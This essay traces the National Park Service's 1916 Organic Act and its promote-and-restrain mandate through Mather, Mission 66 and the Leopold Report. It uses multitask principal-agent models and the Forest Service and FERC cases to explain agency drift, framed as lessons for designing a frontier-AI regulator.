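# The National Park Service's dual mandate and the design of a frontier-AI regulator that must both promote and restrain

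## The 1916 Act and what it asked of one agency

The National Park Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, runs the country's national parks and many of its monuments, seashores, battlefields and historic sites. Congress created it in August 1916 with a short statute now called the Organic Act. In one sentence of the Act, Congress told the new agency to encourage people to use the parks, to regulate that use, and to hand the parks on unharmed. Roads and hotels bring visitors in, but they also damage some of what the visitors came to see. This raises the question, for parks and well beyond them, of whether one agency can both promote and restrain an activity without coming to favor one over the other.

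A dual mandate is a legal charge to one agency to pursue two purposes that can conflict. The promotion duty requires the agency to encourage use, growth or innovation, and the restraint duty requires it to prevent harm by limiting what others may do. Drift is a lasting shift in the agency's decisions towards one purpose without an order from the legislature. A park agency drifts towards promotion if it keeps adding lodges until little wild country remains, and towards restraint if it starts closing trails without evidence of damage. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is one of several causes of drift. An agency full of road engineers, for example, may build too many roads even if no hotel company pressures it.

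Even the label "dual mandate" is disputed for the parks. *Preserving Nature in the National Parks* (Sellars, 1997) reports that Stephen Mather, the agency's first director, spoke of a "double mandate". In *NPS Organic Act*, Martin (2005), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the Service reads the law as a single mission with several components. The term "dual mandate" implies only that the two purposes can conflict in a particular case, so it does not settle the dispute.

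Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same design question. Governments want the growth and discoveries these models may bring, and they also want to prevent the harm the models may do. Various people have already tried to draft a charter for a frontier-AI regulator, and anyone who does so has to decide whether one body should do both jobs.

Legislatures have three main ways to keep such an agency consistent. Ranking establishes which purpose prevails when the two conflict. A tie-break test defines the threshold at which a conflict exists and the procedure the agency must use to decide it. Separation gives promotion and restraint to different bodies. The Organic Act arguably contains a ranking, but it has no tie-break test and puts both duties in one office.

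### The sentence, clause by clause

The key passage of the U.S. Congress's *An Act To establish a National Park Service, and for other purposes* (1916) comes at the end of its opening section and begins with an order to "promote and regulate the use" of the parks. Both verbs take the same object, "use", so the Act imposes the duties to promote and to restrain together. In *The Organic Act* (2007), Galvin, a retired deputy director of the Service, remarks that few discussions of the law dwell on "promote". Since the parks no longer lack visitors, he would take the word to mean spreading the values that the parks have come to represent. That is a generous rereading, since in 1916 promotion meant getting people to visit.

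The Service may promote and regulate the parks only by means that "conform to the fundamental purpose" of the parks. Congress wrote of a single "purpose" but gave it two parts: "to conserve" the scenery, the natural and historic objects and the wildlife, and "to provide for the enjoyment of the same". The last clause requires the Service to provide that enjoyment in a way that "will leave them unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations".

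The Act therefore sets two limits. Use has to fit the purpose, and within that purpose today's enjoyment has to leave the parks unimpaired. On grammar alone, this looks like a fairly clear ranking, but "enjoyment" then returns as the reason for leaving the parks unimpaired. As Sellars points out, the drafter could have written just "unimpaired for future generations". The added reference to enjoyment makes later visitors the stated beneficiaries of conservation.

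### Who wrote it, and what they wanted

By early 1916 there were fourteen national parks and thirty-five national monuments, but no office whose main job was to run them. Each park had its own statute and appropriation. J. Horace McFarland, who led the American Civic Association, started the campaign for a parks bureau in 1910 because he was alarmed by San Francisco's plan to dam the Hetch Hetchy Valley in Yosemite National Park. He believed the threat might never have arisen if Yosemite's law had defined the park's purpose. He recruited the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted Jr., who wrote a definition to cover all the parks.

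Olmsted's first version, from December 1910, was quite different from the final one. It described the parks as agencies for "promoting public recreation and public health" and barred any use contrary to that purpose. Sellars shows that this wording stayed in the working drafts for nearly five years. Walter Fisher, then Secretary of the Interior, raised an objection that drafters of such laws still have to meet. He warned McFarland in 1911 that a statement of purpose could "embarrass the proposed bureau", because anyone who thought an action detrimental to the parks might try to stop it. McFarland replied that the parks needed a "Gibraltar", and that without one the bureau might not understand its job. Fisher gave way. Both men had a point, because a statement of purpose firm enough to protect the parks from a dam also gives opponents a means of challenging the agency.

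"Unimpaired" entered the text on November 1, 1915, when Olmsted dropped the reference to recreation and health and proposed new wording almost in passing, in the last paragraph of a three-page letter. William Kent, a California congressman, introduced a bill with that wording the following January.

Kent's bill, which *Landscape Architecture* printed in *Our National Parks* (1916), barred any action in managing or developing the parks that was "detrimental to the fundamental object" of conserving them and providing for enjoyment that left them unimpaired, unless Congress later made specific provision for it. The bill contained no duty to "promote and regulate", no grazing clause and no power to kill animals. The law Congress passed in August added all three and removed the ban, though a 1978 amendment restored something close to it. For a study of dual mandates these changes are large, because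 they replaced a prohibition with a duty to promote that had a limit attached, although Winks (1997), in *The National Park Service Act of 1916*, the fullest study of what Congress intended, calls them slight.

The campaigners knew their motives were mixed. Mather, who had made a fortune in borax before joining the Interior Department, ran the publicity. He persuaded railroad companies to pay for 275,000 copies of a *National Parks Portfolio*, which went to legislators, editors and civic leaders (Diamant, Carr and Meier, *The Olmsteds and the National Park System*, 2020). Louis Hill, president of the Great Northern Railway, told a parks conference in 1911 that every passenger bound for a park represented "practically a net earning", because the lines were already there. Motoring associations were well represented at the conferences of 1912 and 1915 and, according to Sellars, pressed for more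 public use.

Many conservationists supported the promotion duty as a way to protect the parks, rather than as a reluctant concession to industry. Alfred Runte, in *National Parks*, describes a "pragmatic alliance" between preservationists and railroads that grew out of the fight over Hetch Hetchy. The preservationists lost that fight in 1913, when Congress authorized the dam, and they learned from it that scenery with no economic use was hard to defend. By 1916 many of them, including Olmsted, regarded tourism as the only "dignified exploitation" of a park. As Diamant and colleagues explain, they expected visitors to justify keeping out dams, loggers and livestock, and to give the parks a middle-class constituency.

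Reed Smoot of Utah carried the measure in the Senate. In the House, Kent wanted a bill "as short and uncluttered as possible", and the result was two and a half pages long. Winks adds that Kent knew this brevity would leave future conflicts and ambiguities unsettled. Nobody in the hearings defined "scenery", since everyone present thought they knew what it meant, and Congress also left "unimpaired" undefined. Olmsted had lobbied for a permanent independent board to discuss policy with the director and guard its continuity, but the Act did not include one. Congress did not establish an advisory board for the whole park system until 1935.

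### Two readings of the same words

Winks, a Yale historian, searched the surviving papers of the committee members who handled the bill. He concluded that the sentence contains no contradiction and that Congress saw none. He read "unimpaired" as limiting "enjoyment", so that the Service should provide access but put conservation first where a means of access would impair the parks.

Good evidence supports him. In 1916 Olmsted wrote that making the parks accessible, though very important, was "wholly secondary to the one dominant purpose" of preserving their scenery unimpaired. Kent had told the House a year earlier that a national park must remain "in a state of nature". Even the grazing clause supports him, because it presupposes that a park has a primary purpose. It lets the Secretary of the Interior allow livestock only where this is "not detrimental to the primary purpose" of the park.

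Some of Winks's other arguments are weaker. He notes that "conserve" comes before "enjoyment", and that classical rhetoric puts the most important item first. By the same rule, "promote" would outrank "regulate". He also doubts that such careful men would have let a contradiction through, but careful people leave conflicts unresolved in statutes when they need votes. Horace Albright, Mather's assistant, sat in on the drafting and later recalled that the group knew of the "inherent conflicts between use and preservation" and accepted that the Act alone could not resolve them. Winks himself traces "the true source of the dichotomy of purpose" to the words "promote and regulate".

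Sellars concludes from the founders' own statements that they wanted handsome scenery, tourist revenue and businesslike management. He finds no evidence that Congress or the campaigners sought an exacting preservation of natural conditions. A House report in May 1916 gave the purpose of the parks as "public enjoyment and entertainment". In June Robert Sterling Yard, the campaign's chief publicist, published "Making a Business of Scenery", in which he asked for hotels at every price and roads and trails like Switzerland's.

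The rest of the statute is Sellars's best exhibit. Four powers in its last two sections bear on what "unimpaired" could have meant:

- The Secretary may lease land for visitor accommodation for up to twenty years, so long as the public keeps free access to the natural wonders.
- The Secretary may destroy animals and plants "detrimental to the use" of a park. The yardstick there is use, and Sellars notes that the clause let the existing killing of predators continue.
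- The Secretary may permit grazing in every park except Yellowstone.
- An earlier law of 1901 stays in force, under which the Secretary could allow reservoirs, canals and power lines in Yosemite, Sequoia and General Grant national parks.

Some of these provisions are weaker evidence than others of what Congress meant by "unimpaired". The grazing clause probably had more to do with winning votes. Kent owned a ranch in Nevada and had ranchers among his friends and constituents. Mather privately opposed grazing but needed Kent's support, so he told Congress that the amendment was "very proper". Winks plays down the 1901 law because it named only three parks, and Congress withdrew the power in 1920. The leases are harder to dismiss, and Winks grants that Congress cannot have meant "unimpaired" in its strictest sense while approving hotels in the same Act.

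Kent's own use of "impair" fits the protective reading even less well. He had backed the Hetch Hetchy dam, and Sellars quotes him insisting that a lake "would not impair the beauty of this wonder spot". Kent sponsored the "unimpaired" clause in the House, yet he thought a valley could lie under a reservoir and remain unimpaired. He was stricter at the redwood grove he gave to the nation, where he would not let local botanists pick wildflowers.

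The two historians disagree less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Winks asks which purpose takes priority when enjoyment and conservation conflict, and the text and Olmsted's letters support conservation. Sellars asks what the founders would have counted as a conflict. They would have counted few things, perhaps a dam in the wrong valley or gaudy commercial building, but not a road or a lodge that a good landscape architect had placed well. Both historians can be right, in which case Congress ranked the purposes in 1916 without setting the threshold at which the ranking would apply.

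Galvin, who sides with Winks, more or less concedes this when he writes that there is no fundamental contradiction "if one can define impairment". He considers two proposals for Yellowstone's Old Faithful geyser. One would lay a cable across the ground to a camera so that people could watch at home, and the other would cap the geyser and use its heat to warm nearby buildings. It is easy to tell which of these would impair the geyser. Most of a park manager's decisions fall between these cases, where, as Galvin says, one person may see impairment and another an acceptable impact.

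Olmsted eventually tried to supply a threshold. In 1937, when engineers proposed to carry water through a tunnel under Rocky Mountain National Park, he set out five criteria for judging such schemes, which Winks reproduces. The project's advocates bear the burden of proof. The project must have real national importance and no practical alternative site. It must not endanger the park's value "to the slightest appreciable degree", and any remaining danger must be so slight that the land would still have deserved selection as a park. Finally, the outside purpose must matter so much more to the nation than the park's own that it justifies the loss. These criteria are hard to reconcile, since a project that does no appreciable harm leaves no loss to justify. They do amount to a rough tie-break test, but Olmsted wrote them twenty-one years after the Act, in a private letter. He thought the case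 for the tunnel incomplete, but Congress and the President approved the project.

The 1916 Act left the meaning of "unimpaired" to whoever held office. The grazing clause depends on the Secretary's "judgment" and the clause on animals on his "discretion", and the Act set up no outside body to question either. Mather and then Albright, two of the men who had campaigned for the law, directed the agency for its first seventeen years. According to Sellars, neither ever questioned his own understanding of what the law meant.

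## How the parks were run while the purposes were unranked, 1916 to the 1970s

Over the winter of 1917–18, Albright drafted a policy statement setting out his and Mather's understanding of the law. Prominent conservationists reviewed it, and Franklin Lane, the Secretary of the Interior, issued it in May 1918 as a letter to Mather. Sellars reports that Albright later called the Lane letter the Service's "basic creed".

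In the letter, which the National Park Service's *America's National Park System* reprints in full, Lane told Mather to keep the parks in "absolutely unimpaired form" and made every Service activity "subordinate" to preserving them in essentially their natural state. This looks like a firmer ranking than Congress had written. But most of the letter is about visitors. Lane admitted cars and motorcycles to every park, wanted luxurious hotels as well as cheap camps, and told Mather to work with tourist bureaus and motoring associations to publicize the parks.

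Lane's detailed rules allowed for both aims. He banned commercial use of the parks unless a law allowed it or it served "the accommodation and entertainment of visitors", so the ban did not cover tourism. He also forbade summer homes, but his reason was that cottages could shut the public out of lakes and streams and so ruin a "national playground system". Lane put preservation first in the letter, but he gave Mather no way to tell when a road or a hotel had begun to harm it.

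### Building for visitors

Mather had practical reasons to want crowds. Congress decided each year how much money the parks would get, and some got none. In his *Letter from Stephen Tyng Mather to Alexander J. Forbes* (1918), he regretted that he could do little for Lassen Volcanic National Park in California because Congress had appropriated nothing for it. He also faced competition from the US Forest Service, whose supporters said it could run the parks at little extra cost. Mather replied in 1925 that the parks were "more truly national playgrounds than are the forests", and Sellars thinks the rivalry made him more inclined to promote tourism.

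The strategy worked. Recorded visits rose from 326,506 in 1916 to 3.0 million in 1929, according to the National Park Service's *Visitation Numbers*. Mather's lobbying won more road money in 1924, and a ten-year, $51 million road program followed in 1927. When he retired in 1929, the parks had 1,298 miles of road and 3,903 miles of trail, some of it older than the agency. He encouraged golf courses in Yosemite and Yellowstone so that tourists would stay longer, and Albright campaigned to bring the 1932 Winter Olympics to Yosemite.

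Mather did oppose some development. He did not want the parks "gridironed" with roads, and he objected to a highway across Sequoia National Park. He also opposed a cable car over the Grand Canyon that Albright supported. Both men had helped to write the law, so their disagreement suggests how little it had settled. The park superintendents acknowledged in 1922 that there was "no sharp line between necessary, proper development and harmful over-development".

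As Sellars describes it, the Service asked whether a project met the needs of tourists and, where possible, whether it would blend with the landscape. Roads, trails and lodges usually passed this test, while dams and mines failed. When Idaho's congressmen sought dams in Yellowstone in 1919, Lane backed them, and Mather threatened to resign rather than support them. Lane left office in 1920, his next two successors opposed the dams, and the bills failed. But the test meant that the Service mostly restrained outsiders, such as irrigators and power companies, and put far less restraint on its own engineers or on the hotel companies, which Lane had told Mather to shield from competition.

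### Managing the animals for the view

Mather and Albright judged wildlife by what it added to a visit. Sellars calls the result "facade management", meaning that the Service looked after the scenic surface of nature. Tourists liked deer, elk and antelope, so rangers and hired hunters shot, trapped and poisoned the animals that preyed on them. The predators they targeted at various times included wolves, cougars, coyotes, badgers, otters and mink. Rangers could often sell some of the pelts to supplement their pay. For a time in the 1920s, they also destroyed pelican eggs in Yellowstone to save trout for anglers.

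By 1931 wolves and cougars had nearly vanished from the national parks outside Alaska. That year Albright, by then director, declared predators "integral parts" of the parks' wildlife, but the declaration still allowed rangers to shoot coyotes that endangered other species. Yellowstone continued what a Service report called "wholesale coyote killing" until the autumn of 1933.

Fish had a similar history. About 40 percent of Yellowstone's waters held no fish when Congress created the park, according to the National Park Service's *Fish Management*, and managers stocked many of them for sport. The Service now says that policy changed in the mid-1930s to exclude nonnative species, but Sellars's account suggests the change was limited. The written policy of 1936 still allowed managers to stock nonnative fish where those fish already lived and provided better fishing, if the superintendent and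 the director approved. A year later the Service reported that twenty million eggs of two nonnative trout had been collected near Yellowstone's west boundary, and that a fifth of them went back into park waters. Some effects remain, and *Troubled Waters*, from the National Parks Conservation Association, an advocacy group, reports nonnative rainbow trout in around 90 park watersheds.

Rangers also fed bears in front of bleachers full of tourists, and foresters put out natural fires because burned hillsides spoiled the view. Few people in the agency were in a position to object, because the Service hired its own engineers and landscape architects but borrowed its scientists from other bureaus, as Lane had advised. For advice on predators, it relied on the Bureau of Biological Survey, which had a different job: killing them across the country on behalf of ranchers and farmers. The Service generally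 accepted that bureau's list of harmful species when deciding what to preserve.

The people doing this believed they were obeying the law. During Mather's years, Sellars writes, the Service seemed to define an unimpaired park as "a carefully and properly developed park". They reasoned roughly that Congress wanted people to enjoy the parks, which required roads and lodging; that a building suited to the landscape did not spoil what visitors had come to see; and that land without buildings was untouched, whatever had happened to its wolves or fish. A park with handsome lodges and a large, empty backcountry therefore met the legal standard. Colleagues put the idea on Mather's memorial plaque, which credits him with policies under which the parks would be "developed and conserved unimpaired".

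This reading gave the Service almost no way to discover that it was wrong. If good design prevents impairment, only a badly designed project can impair a park, and the agency's own landscape architects judged the designs. In 1925 the biologist Charles Adams argued that the Service could not preserve the parks adequately without a knowledge of ecology. Sellars finds that Adams's critique had little if any effect.

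### The biologists' reading

A different reading came from inside the agency. In 1928 George Wright, a biologist with private means who worked as a naturalist at Yosemite, offered to fund a survey of park wildlife, and at first he paid for it himself. His team's 1933 report, known as *Fauna No. 1*, called for proper research before any interference with plants or animals. It recommended that rangers kill predators only to save a prey species from immediate extermination, and only if the predator was not itself in danger. The Service adopted these recommendations as official policy.

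The policy outlasted the staff who could apply it. The Service's wildlife division had grown to 27 biologists by 1936, paid largely with emergency relief money, but Wright had died by then. In August 1938 ten biologists were left, only four of them paid from the regular budget. In January 1940 a wider reorganization of the Interior Department moved the remaining biologists to the Biological Survey, apparently without protest from the Park Service. Sellars attributes much of the biologists' weakness to isolation, since no public organization in the 1930s was demanding scientific management of the parks. Relief money had also made recreation and construction far larger parts of the agency's work.

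Ignorance explains only some of the resistance they met. In 1937 Adolph Murie, a Service biologist, began studying Yellowstone's coyotes and found that they had a "negligible" effect on elk. According to Sellars, some senior managers apparently wanted to fire him, although the director, Arno Cammerer, accepted his findings. Albright, who had left the Service by then, wrote that he would go on killing coyotes on the antelope range whatever the research found. He explained that tourists rarely saw coyotes there and that they liked antelope. More data would not have settled this dispute, because Albright and Murie disagreed about what the parks were for.

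After the Second World War the biologists returned to between six and eight posts. In 1951 the Service employed about 140 landscape architects.

### Mission 66

By the early 1950s the parks had too many visitors, where Mather had worried about too few. Visits rose from 20.5 million in 1941 to 48.9 million in 1955, while Congress left roads, campgrounds and staff housing to decay. In 1953 the historian Bernard DeVoto proposed in *Harper's Magazine* that the government close many of the most popular parks until Congress would pay for them. Sellars reports that the Service had apparently encouraged him privately.

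Conrad Wirth, a landscape architect who became director in 1951, responded with Mission 66, a ten-year building program timed to end on the agency's fiftieth anniversary. He copied its financing from the dam and highway agencies. He thought a single package with something for the parks in the state of every member of Congress would be "hard to stop" once it had begun. *Mission 66 Proposal to Eisenhower Cabinet* (1956) records that Wirth forecast at least 80 million visitors in 1966 when he presented the plan to President Eisenhower. He asked for about $154 million over ten years on top of the $629 million that existing budgets implied.

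Congress gave more, about $1 billion by 1966. Mackintosh, in *Parks and People*, describes the whole sum as money for Mission 66 development, but according to Documenting the American South, a digital archive, it also covered land, new staff and general operations. The program built 1,197 miles of road, rebuilt another 1,570, and added 575 campgrounds, 114 visitor centers, 1,239 employee homes, and parking for nearly 50,000 vehicles. Visits reached 129.3 million in 1966, about 60 percent above Wirth's forecast. More than fifty parks joined the system in those years and absorbed some of the increase.

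The planners went back to the 1916 sentence to justify the work. The National Park Service's *Mission 66 for the National Park System* (1956) reads the Act as charging the agency with one thing, "to promote and regulate the use of the parks". It treats protection as an absolute requirement but "not an end in itself", because the point of protection was to secure the right kind of enjoyment. Another of the planners' papers, the National Park Service's *Mission 66*, instead lists preservation as "the basic requirement". The agency could honestly publish both statements because no rule ranked the two purposes.

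Wirth's practical argument was better than his critics allowed. Visitors were coming anyway, and a good path or parking lot keeps people and cars off the meadow beside it. Lemuel Garrison, who chaired the Mission 66 steering committee, called this the "paradox of protection by development". But hardly anyone checked whether it worked. Mission 66 spent an average of about $100 million a year, while the 1958 research budget for the entire park system, excluding biologists' salaries, was $28,000. Victor Cahalane, the chief biologist, had resigned in 1955 when he saw that the program would include little for biology. The planners missed that improving old fire roads made it easier for hikers to reach the backcountry, which the program was supposed to spare.

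Opposition came from conservation groups that had once been friendly. In the Everglades, the Service paved the road to Flamingo, where a sixty-room motel and a marina were built and dredgers cut into Florida Bay. In Yosemite, it planned to blast glacier-polished granite beside Tenaya Lake to widen a road. The Sierra Club had approved that road's original route, but David Brower, its executive director, told Wirth that he was now dealing with a "different Sierra Club". In 1958, the photographer Ansel Adams complained that no law adequately defined what was proper in a national park, and he asked for a restatement of the 1916 Act.

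### The Leopold Report

Change came through Secretary of the Interior Stewart Udall, who took an interest in a critical internal report of 1961, *Get the Facts, and Put Them to Work*. Reviews by outside scientists followed. The best known is the Leopold Report of 1963, named after the committee's chairman, A. Starker Leopold. Its main recommendation was that the Service maintain, "or where necessary" recreate, each park's plant and animal communities as nearly as possible as they were when white people first visited. The committee wrote that a park should be "a vignette of primitive America".

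This gave managers a different standard from Mather's. They now had to compare a park's plant and animal communities with an earlier state, rather than ask whether a development looked right, and the comparison required biologists. In 1964 the Service appointed a chief scientist and set up a division for natural science. *Revisiting the Organic Act* (Keiter 2011) describes the policy that followed, under which managers let most wildfires burn, stopped feeding bears and other animals, and intervened sparingly to control wildlife numbers. This policy was more hands-off than the report's approach, since recreating a lost landscape can take a lot of intervention. Visits kept rising, reaching 168 million in 1970 and 215 million in 1976.

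### Drift, or what Congress wanted?

Sellars's history is the main source for the charge against the Service, but he also makes the best case for its defense. In *The Roots of National Park Management* (1992), he points out that Congress paid for tourism development for decades and never insisted on scientific management. Congress also created parkways, seashores and recreation areas for heavy public use. In effect, he writes, Congress "sanctioned" the Service's reading of the Act. This argument is persuasive for roads, hotels and even the killing of predators, since none of them departed from what the founders had accepted.

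The political defense, that crowds kept the parks safe, also has some support. Mission 66 paid for a road and visitor facilities at Hurricane Ridge in Olympic National Park to raise visitor numbers and so block the timber companies. Echo Park, a canyon in Dinosaur National Monument, is a less clear case. Conservation groups encouraged river trips there to fight a proposed dam, and the number of rafters rose from fifty in 1950 to more than nine hundred in 1954. The government dropped the dam in 1955. Nine hundred people can be a vocal political group, but they are not mass tourism, and the improved road came only after the canyon was safe.

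Congress's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Service designed the program, and it packaged the money so that few members would want to oppose it. Olaus Murie, president of the Wilderness Society, told Wirth that the inspiration for some of the new roads came from the "Service itself" and not from the public. Congress could hardly have weighed ecological damage that the Service had barely studied. Research before interference had been the Service's official policy since the 1930s, but Mission 66 went ahead largely without that research.

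Perhaps the most telling evidence of drift is that the Park Service kept building even as its reason for building reversed. Mather built because the parks had too few visitors to be politically secure, while Wirth built because they had too many to handle. When an agency responds to opposite problems with the same remedy, its habits and staffing are probably part of the reason.

Yet under a strict definition of drift, the Leopold reforms may be the best example from this period. They were a lasting shift, this time towards restraint, and Keiter stresses that the Service made it without Congress changing its statutory duties. Anyone who faults Mission 66 because Congress never ordered the Service to put visitors first has to explain why letting forests burn was different. It may well have been the better policy, but its legal basis was the same undefined word, "unimpaired", which later officials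 could have read differently again.

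## Why agencies with two purposes drift

Economists and political scientists have general explanations for why an agency with two purposes leans towards one of them. Several apply even when the staff believe they are carrying out the law, as Mather's and Wirth's did. The simplest explanation is that some results are easier to see than others. Wirth could report every mile of Mission 66 road to Congress, but he had almost no figures on what the roads did to the land.

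### Effort goes where people can see it

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but sees only rough signals of the effort that goes into each. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission based on those signals, and the worker divides effort among the tasks by weighing the extra pay against the extra work. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but barely measure curiosity, so a bigger bonus leads the teacher to put more effort into drilling and less into everything else.

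Suppose the employer can measure the first task but not the second. The best commission on the first task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The second task loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort for each unit the first one gains. If the tasks compete for the same hours, this ratio is positive, and the employer should pay a smaller commission, or sometimes none. If doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the commission should be larger.

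Congress can reward agencies through hearings, budgets and changes to what they are in charge of. Biber (2009), a law professor, applies the model to agencies on that basis in *Too Many Things to Do*, while granting that these rewards are blunter than a company's. He adds that the distortion appears even when officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure that they do. It therefore has to monitor them, and it can reward only what it sees. If this is right, an agency can drift without being captured by industry.

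An invented agency with 100 staff illustrates the size of the effect. It puts p of them on promotion and r on restraint. The public gets a benefit of 3√p + 10√r, so the same number of staff produces more benefit in restraint than in promotion, and each extra employee on either side adds less than the one before. But people notice only a share q of the harm the agency prevents, so an agency that wants to look good maximizes 3√p + 10q√r. Its best split is r/p = (10q/3)², where one more employee would add the same visible credit on either side. Since p + r = 100, p = 100 / (1 + (10q/3)²).

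| Share of avoided harm that anyone notices (q) | Staff on promotion | Staff on restraint | Actual public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 92 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 31 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 97 | 3 | 46 |

The agency's preferences and the true value of restraint are the same in every row. At q = 0.2, a conscientious director who kept 92 people on restraint would earn about 28 points of visible credit, while one who moved most of them to promotion would earn 36.

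Suppose Congress ranks restraint first, and overseers respond by giving double credit for every avoided harm they notice. Promotion then falls from 69 staff to 36 at q = 0.2, but only from 97 to 90 at q = 0.05. To restore the original 8, overseers would have to multiply the credit for restraint by 1/q, or 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. A ranking therefore helps only as far as it offsets the low visibility of restraint, and nobody can work out the right multiplier, because q depends on harm that people failed to notice. An absolute ranking, under which the agency may promote only once it has done enough restraining, avoids the multiplier, but someone must then judge what is enough, which also requires seeing the harm. Doubling q has the same effect on staffing as doubling the credit, so better measurement can partly substitute for a ranking.

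Holmstrom and Milgrom draw other remedies from their model. One is to weaken the reward for the measurable task, which for a park agency might mean that Congress stops judging it by visitor numbers. Another is to divide the jobs, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to monitor and another the hard ones. A third is to forbid activities that compete for the worker's time, and they suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also concede that some tasks can't be divided between workers. A factory hand paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care, because speed and care are part of the same job.

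Under the same model, an agency drifts towards restraint if accidents make headlines and lost benefits go unnoticed. The balance can also change over time. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior: Oscillating Priorities* proposes that the goal a financial regulator favors depends on its history, political control and how turbulent the economy is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must make sure that new drugs are safe and effective and also review them promptly. Anyone can see whether the agency met a review deadline, while a safety problem may take years to emerge. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA approvals bunched just before such deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. The multitask model would predict this, but the finding doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, because drugs weren't randomly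 assigned to be approved near a deadline. A difficult application may both take longer to review and lead to a riskier drug.

### Why agencies leave the second purpose unmeasured

An agency that wants credit for all its work has a reason to measure the neglected part better. Much of Biber's article explains why agencies often fail to do this. Some things are hard to count, such as endangered animals, which tend to be rare and shy. A researcher in the 1980s estimated that full information on yearly changes in one bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Other goals depend on judgment. Surveys by the government and environmental groups, each counting their own way, have put the area of federal land in Utah that qualifies as wilderness at anywhere from 3.4 million to over 9 million acres.

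Staffing adds to the difficulty. Government often pays skilled people less than industry does, so agencies attract them with a mission and tend to hire from whichever profession suits it. These employees are committed, but they may have little interest in measuring anything outside that mission.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, Mather's old rival. Congress first told it to look after timber and water supplies. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the Service's founder, ghost-wrote a letter of instruction from the Secretary of Agriculture that dedicated the forests to use, much as Albright would later draft Lane's letter for the parks. By the 1950s more than nine in ten of the Service's professional staff were foresters. In 1960 Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish to the Service's job, and in 1976 it required the Service to provide for a diversity of plants and animals. Shortly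 after the 1960 law, the chief assured timber executives that the highest sustained yield of timber was still a primary goal. Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s.

Timber was easy to count, and the Forest Service judged its field staff partly by whether they met their quotas. Some of its planning software required a minimum harvest regardless of the effect on other resources. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, the Service was slow to collect information. A historian of the dispute, cited by Biber, attributes this to officials' "fundamental desire not to know more". In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages other federal land, regularly skipped the wildlife monitoring that their own plans called for.

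The invented agency above could not change q. The Forest Service seems to have helped keep q low. That is a worse problem for anyone drafting a mandate, because the agency that must report the harm is also the one the report would embarrass. The Park Service was in a similar position during Mission 66.

Biber doesn't claim that measurement and culture fully explain this case. The White House and members of Congress pressed for more logging, and the Service kept some of the money from timber sales to pay for roads and staff. With so many causes, we can't tell from a single case how much each one mattered. But attitudes in the Service changed by the 1990s as it hired from a wider range of professions, which gives the staffing explanation some support.

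Congress has tried to force this kind of change. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major actions. By 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full impact statements and around 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber thinks the documents may have mattered less than the experts agencies had to hire to write them. By his account, the law often led agencies to make small, cheap improvements to projects they had already chosen, but less often changed which projects they chose. It worked best where courts or outside groups kept up the pressure. He also warns that an agency's culture can change so much that it starts to neglect the purpose it used to favor.

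### Pressure from committees and other agencies

People who profit from an activity usually know that they do. A timber company can send someone to a hearing, but the "future generations" in the Organic Act cannot. Some lobbying goes directly to the agency, but much of it goes through Congress.

Sellars defended the Park Service on the grounds that Congress had approved of tourism by paying for it. *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2003) complicates that defense by disputing the usual assumption that oversight committees enforce the wishes of the majority that passed a law. It argues that committee members compete for control of an agency, both with each other and with that past majority, and that a small group may pull the agency away from what the statute requires. An empirical test on decisions by the US Fish and Wildlife Service supports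 the argument.

The Forest Service shows how this can happen. Members from timber-producing states and districts traditionally held more than their share of seats on the subcommittees that funded it. Their reports on spending bills could contain timber quotas, and Congress as a whole can amend a bill but not a committee's report. By the definition of drift used here, an agency that follows such a report against its statute is still drifting, because Congress as a whole never gave the order. In practice, drift is hard to distinguish from obedience, because a Congress that sees the quotas year after year and does nothing has arguably accepted them. Biber allows that there may then be no problem to solve.

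Other agencies can lobby too, and Congress can use their lobbying to strengthen a neglected purpose. The best evidence comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own. Handler explains in *Savior, Villain, or Victim?* that FERC must now weigh the projects' environmental effects equally with their economic benefits. But for a long time it gave priority to approving and renewing licenses quickly, and the committees that oversaw it encouraged this. In 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act, which required FERC to take comments from state and federal fish and wildlife agencies more seriously.

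DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, tested whether this made a difference. By Biber's account, their statistical analysis showed that FERC consistently attached more environmental conditions to licenses after the change, and that this went along with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. Two other studies point the same way:

- *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) covers 933 recommendations that wildlife agencies made on 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 law substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect.
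- *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* uses nearly 500 licenses issued from 1983 to 2005. Legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influence on what FERC decided.

This is fairly strong evidence that FERC responded to a change in the rules, since the new law changed its behavior more than a new president did. It is weaker evidence that the lobbying itself caused the change. The law's timing in 1986 wasn't random, and the concern about rivers that led Congress to pass it could have influenced FERC in other ways. DeShazo and Freeman also left the possible effect of lawsuits out of their analysis.

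Which agency does the lobbying matters a great deal. In Biber's account, the method works because the second agency's mission fits the neglected purpose, so it has no reason to avoid measuring that purpose. In its first decades, the Park Service instead took advice on predators from a bureau whose job was to kill them. The agency that receives the advice can also ignore it unless Congress or a court insists otherwise.

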